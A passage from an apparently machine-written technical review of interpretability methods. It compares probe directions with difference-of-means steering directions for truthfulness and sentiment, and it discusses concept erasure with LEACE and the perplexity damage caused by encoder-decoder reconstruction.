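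How well a probe reads a concept is also a poor guide to which direction will change the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested a family of directions

w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the two class averages, Σ_W is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w resembles the weights of a trained classifier. As λ grows, it approaches the plain difference of means. For each direction, they measured how well it separated the classes and how much adding it to the activations changed the model's behaviour. They adjusted the strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

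For both concepts and in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probing direction was. Across ten layers per model, this held in 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and layer. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes sometimes changed behaviour 27% to 56% more than the difference of means did, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering.

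The toy model suggests why a direction that works well as a probe can work badly for steering. The best sentiment probe has weights (0.8, −0.6), and adding these to an activation is equivalent to raising sentiment by 1.25 and lowering truth by 0.75. If the model then judged the statement false, an experimenter might conclude that it uses sentiment to judge truth, even though the edit had changed truth directly. Steering along the difference of means from balanced data, (1, 0), avoids this mistake.

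Testing whether a model uses the remaining nonlinear sentiment information is harder, because the edited activation has to go back into the model. *MANCE* points out that Obliviator can change the number of coordinates, in which case its output no longer fits the model. The decoder of Simai and colleagues returns activations of the right size, but using it at every step of text generation in Qwen2.5-7B raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding the activations without changing the concept did similar damage, so the damage came from the reconstruction. Any test of this kind therefore needs a control in which the activation passes through the same encoder and decoder but keeps its sentiment.

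A better experiment would apply LEACE, then compare two further edits of equal size that keep the activation's dimensions. One would remove the remaining sentiment, and the other would remove an unrelated concept that a nonlinear probe can read just as easily. If only the first changed the model's answers about which statements are true, the model would probably be using the leftover sentiment to judge truth. If neither did, the leftover sentiment would probably matter little for those answers, although the model might hold a second copy of sentiment that the edits missed.
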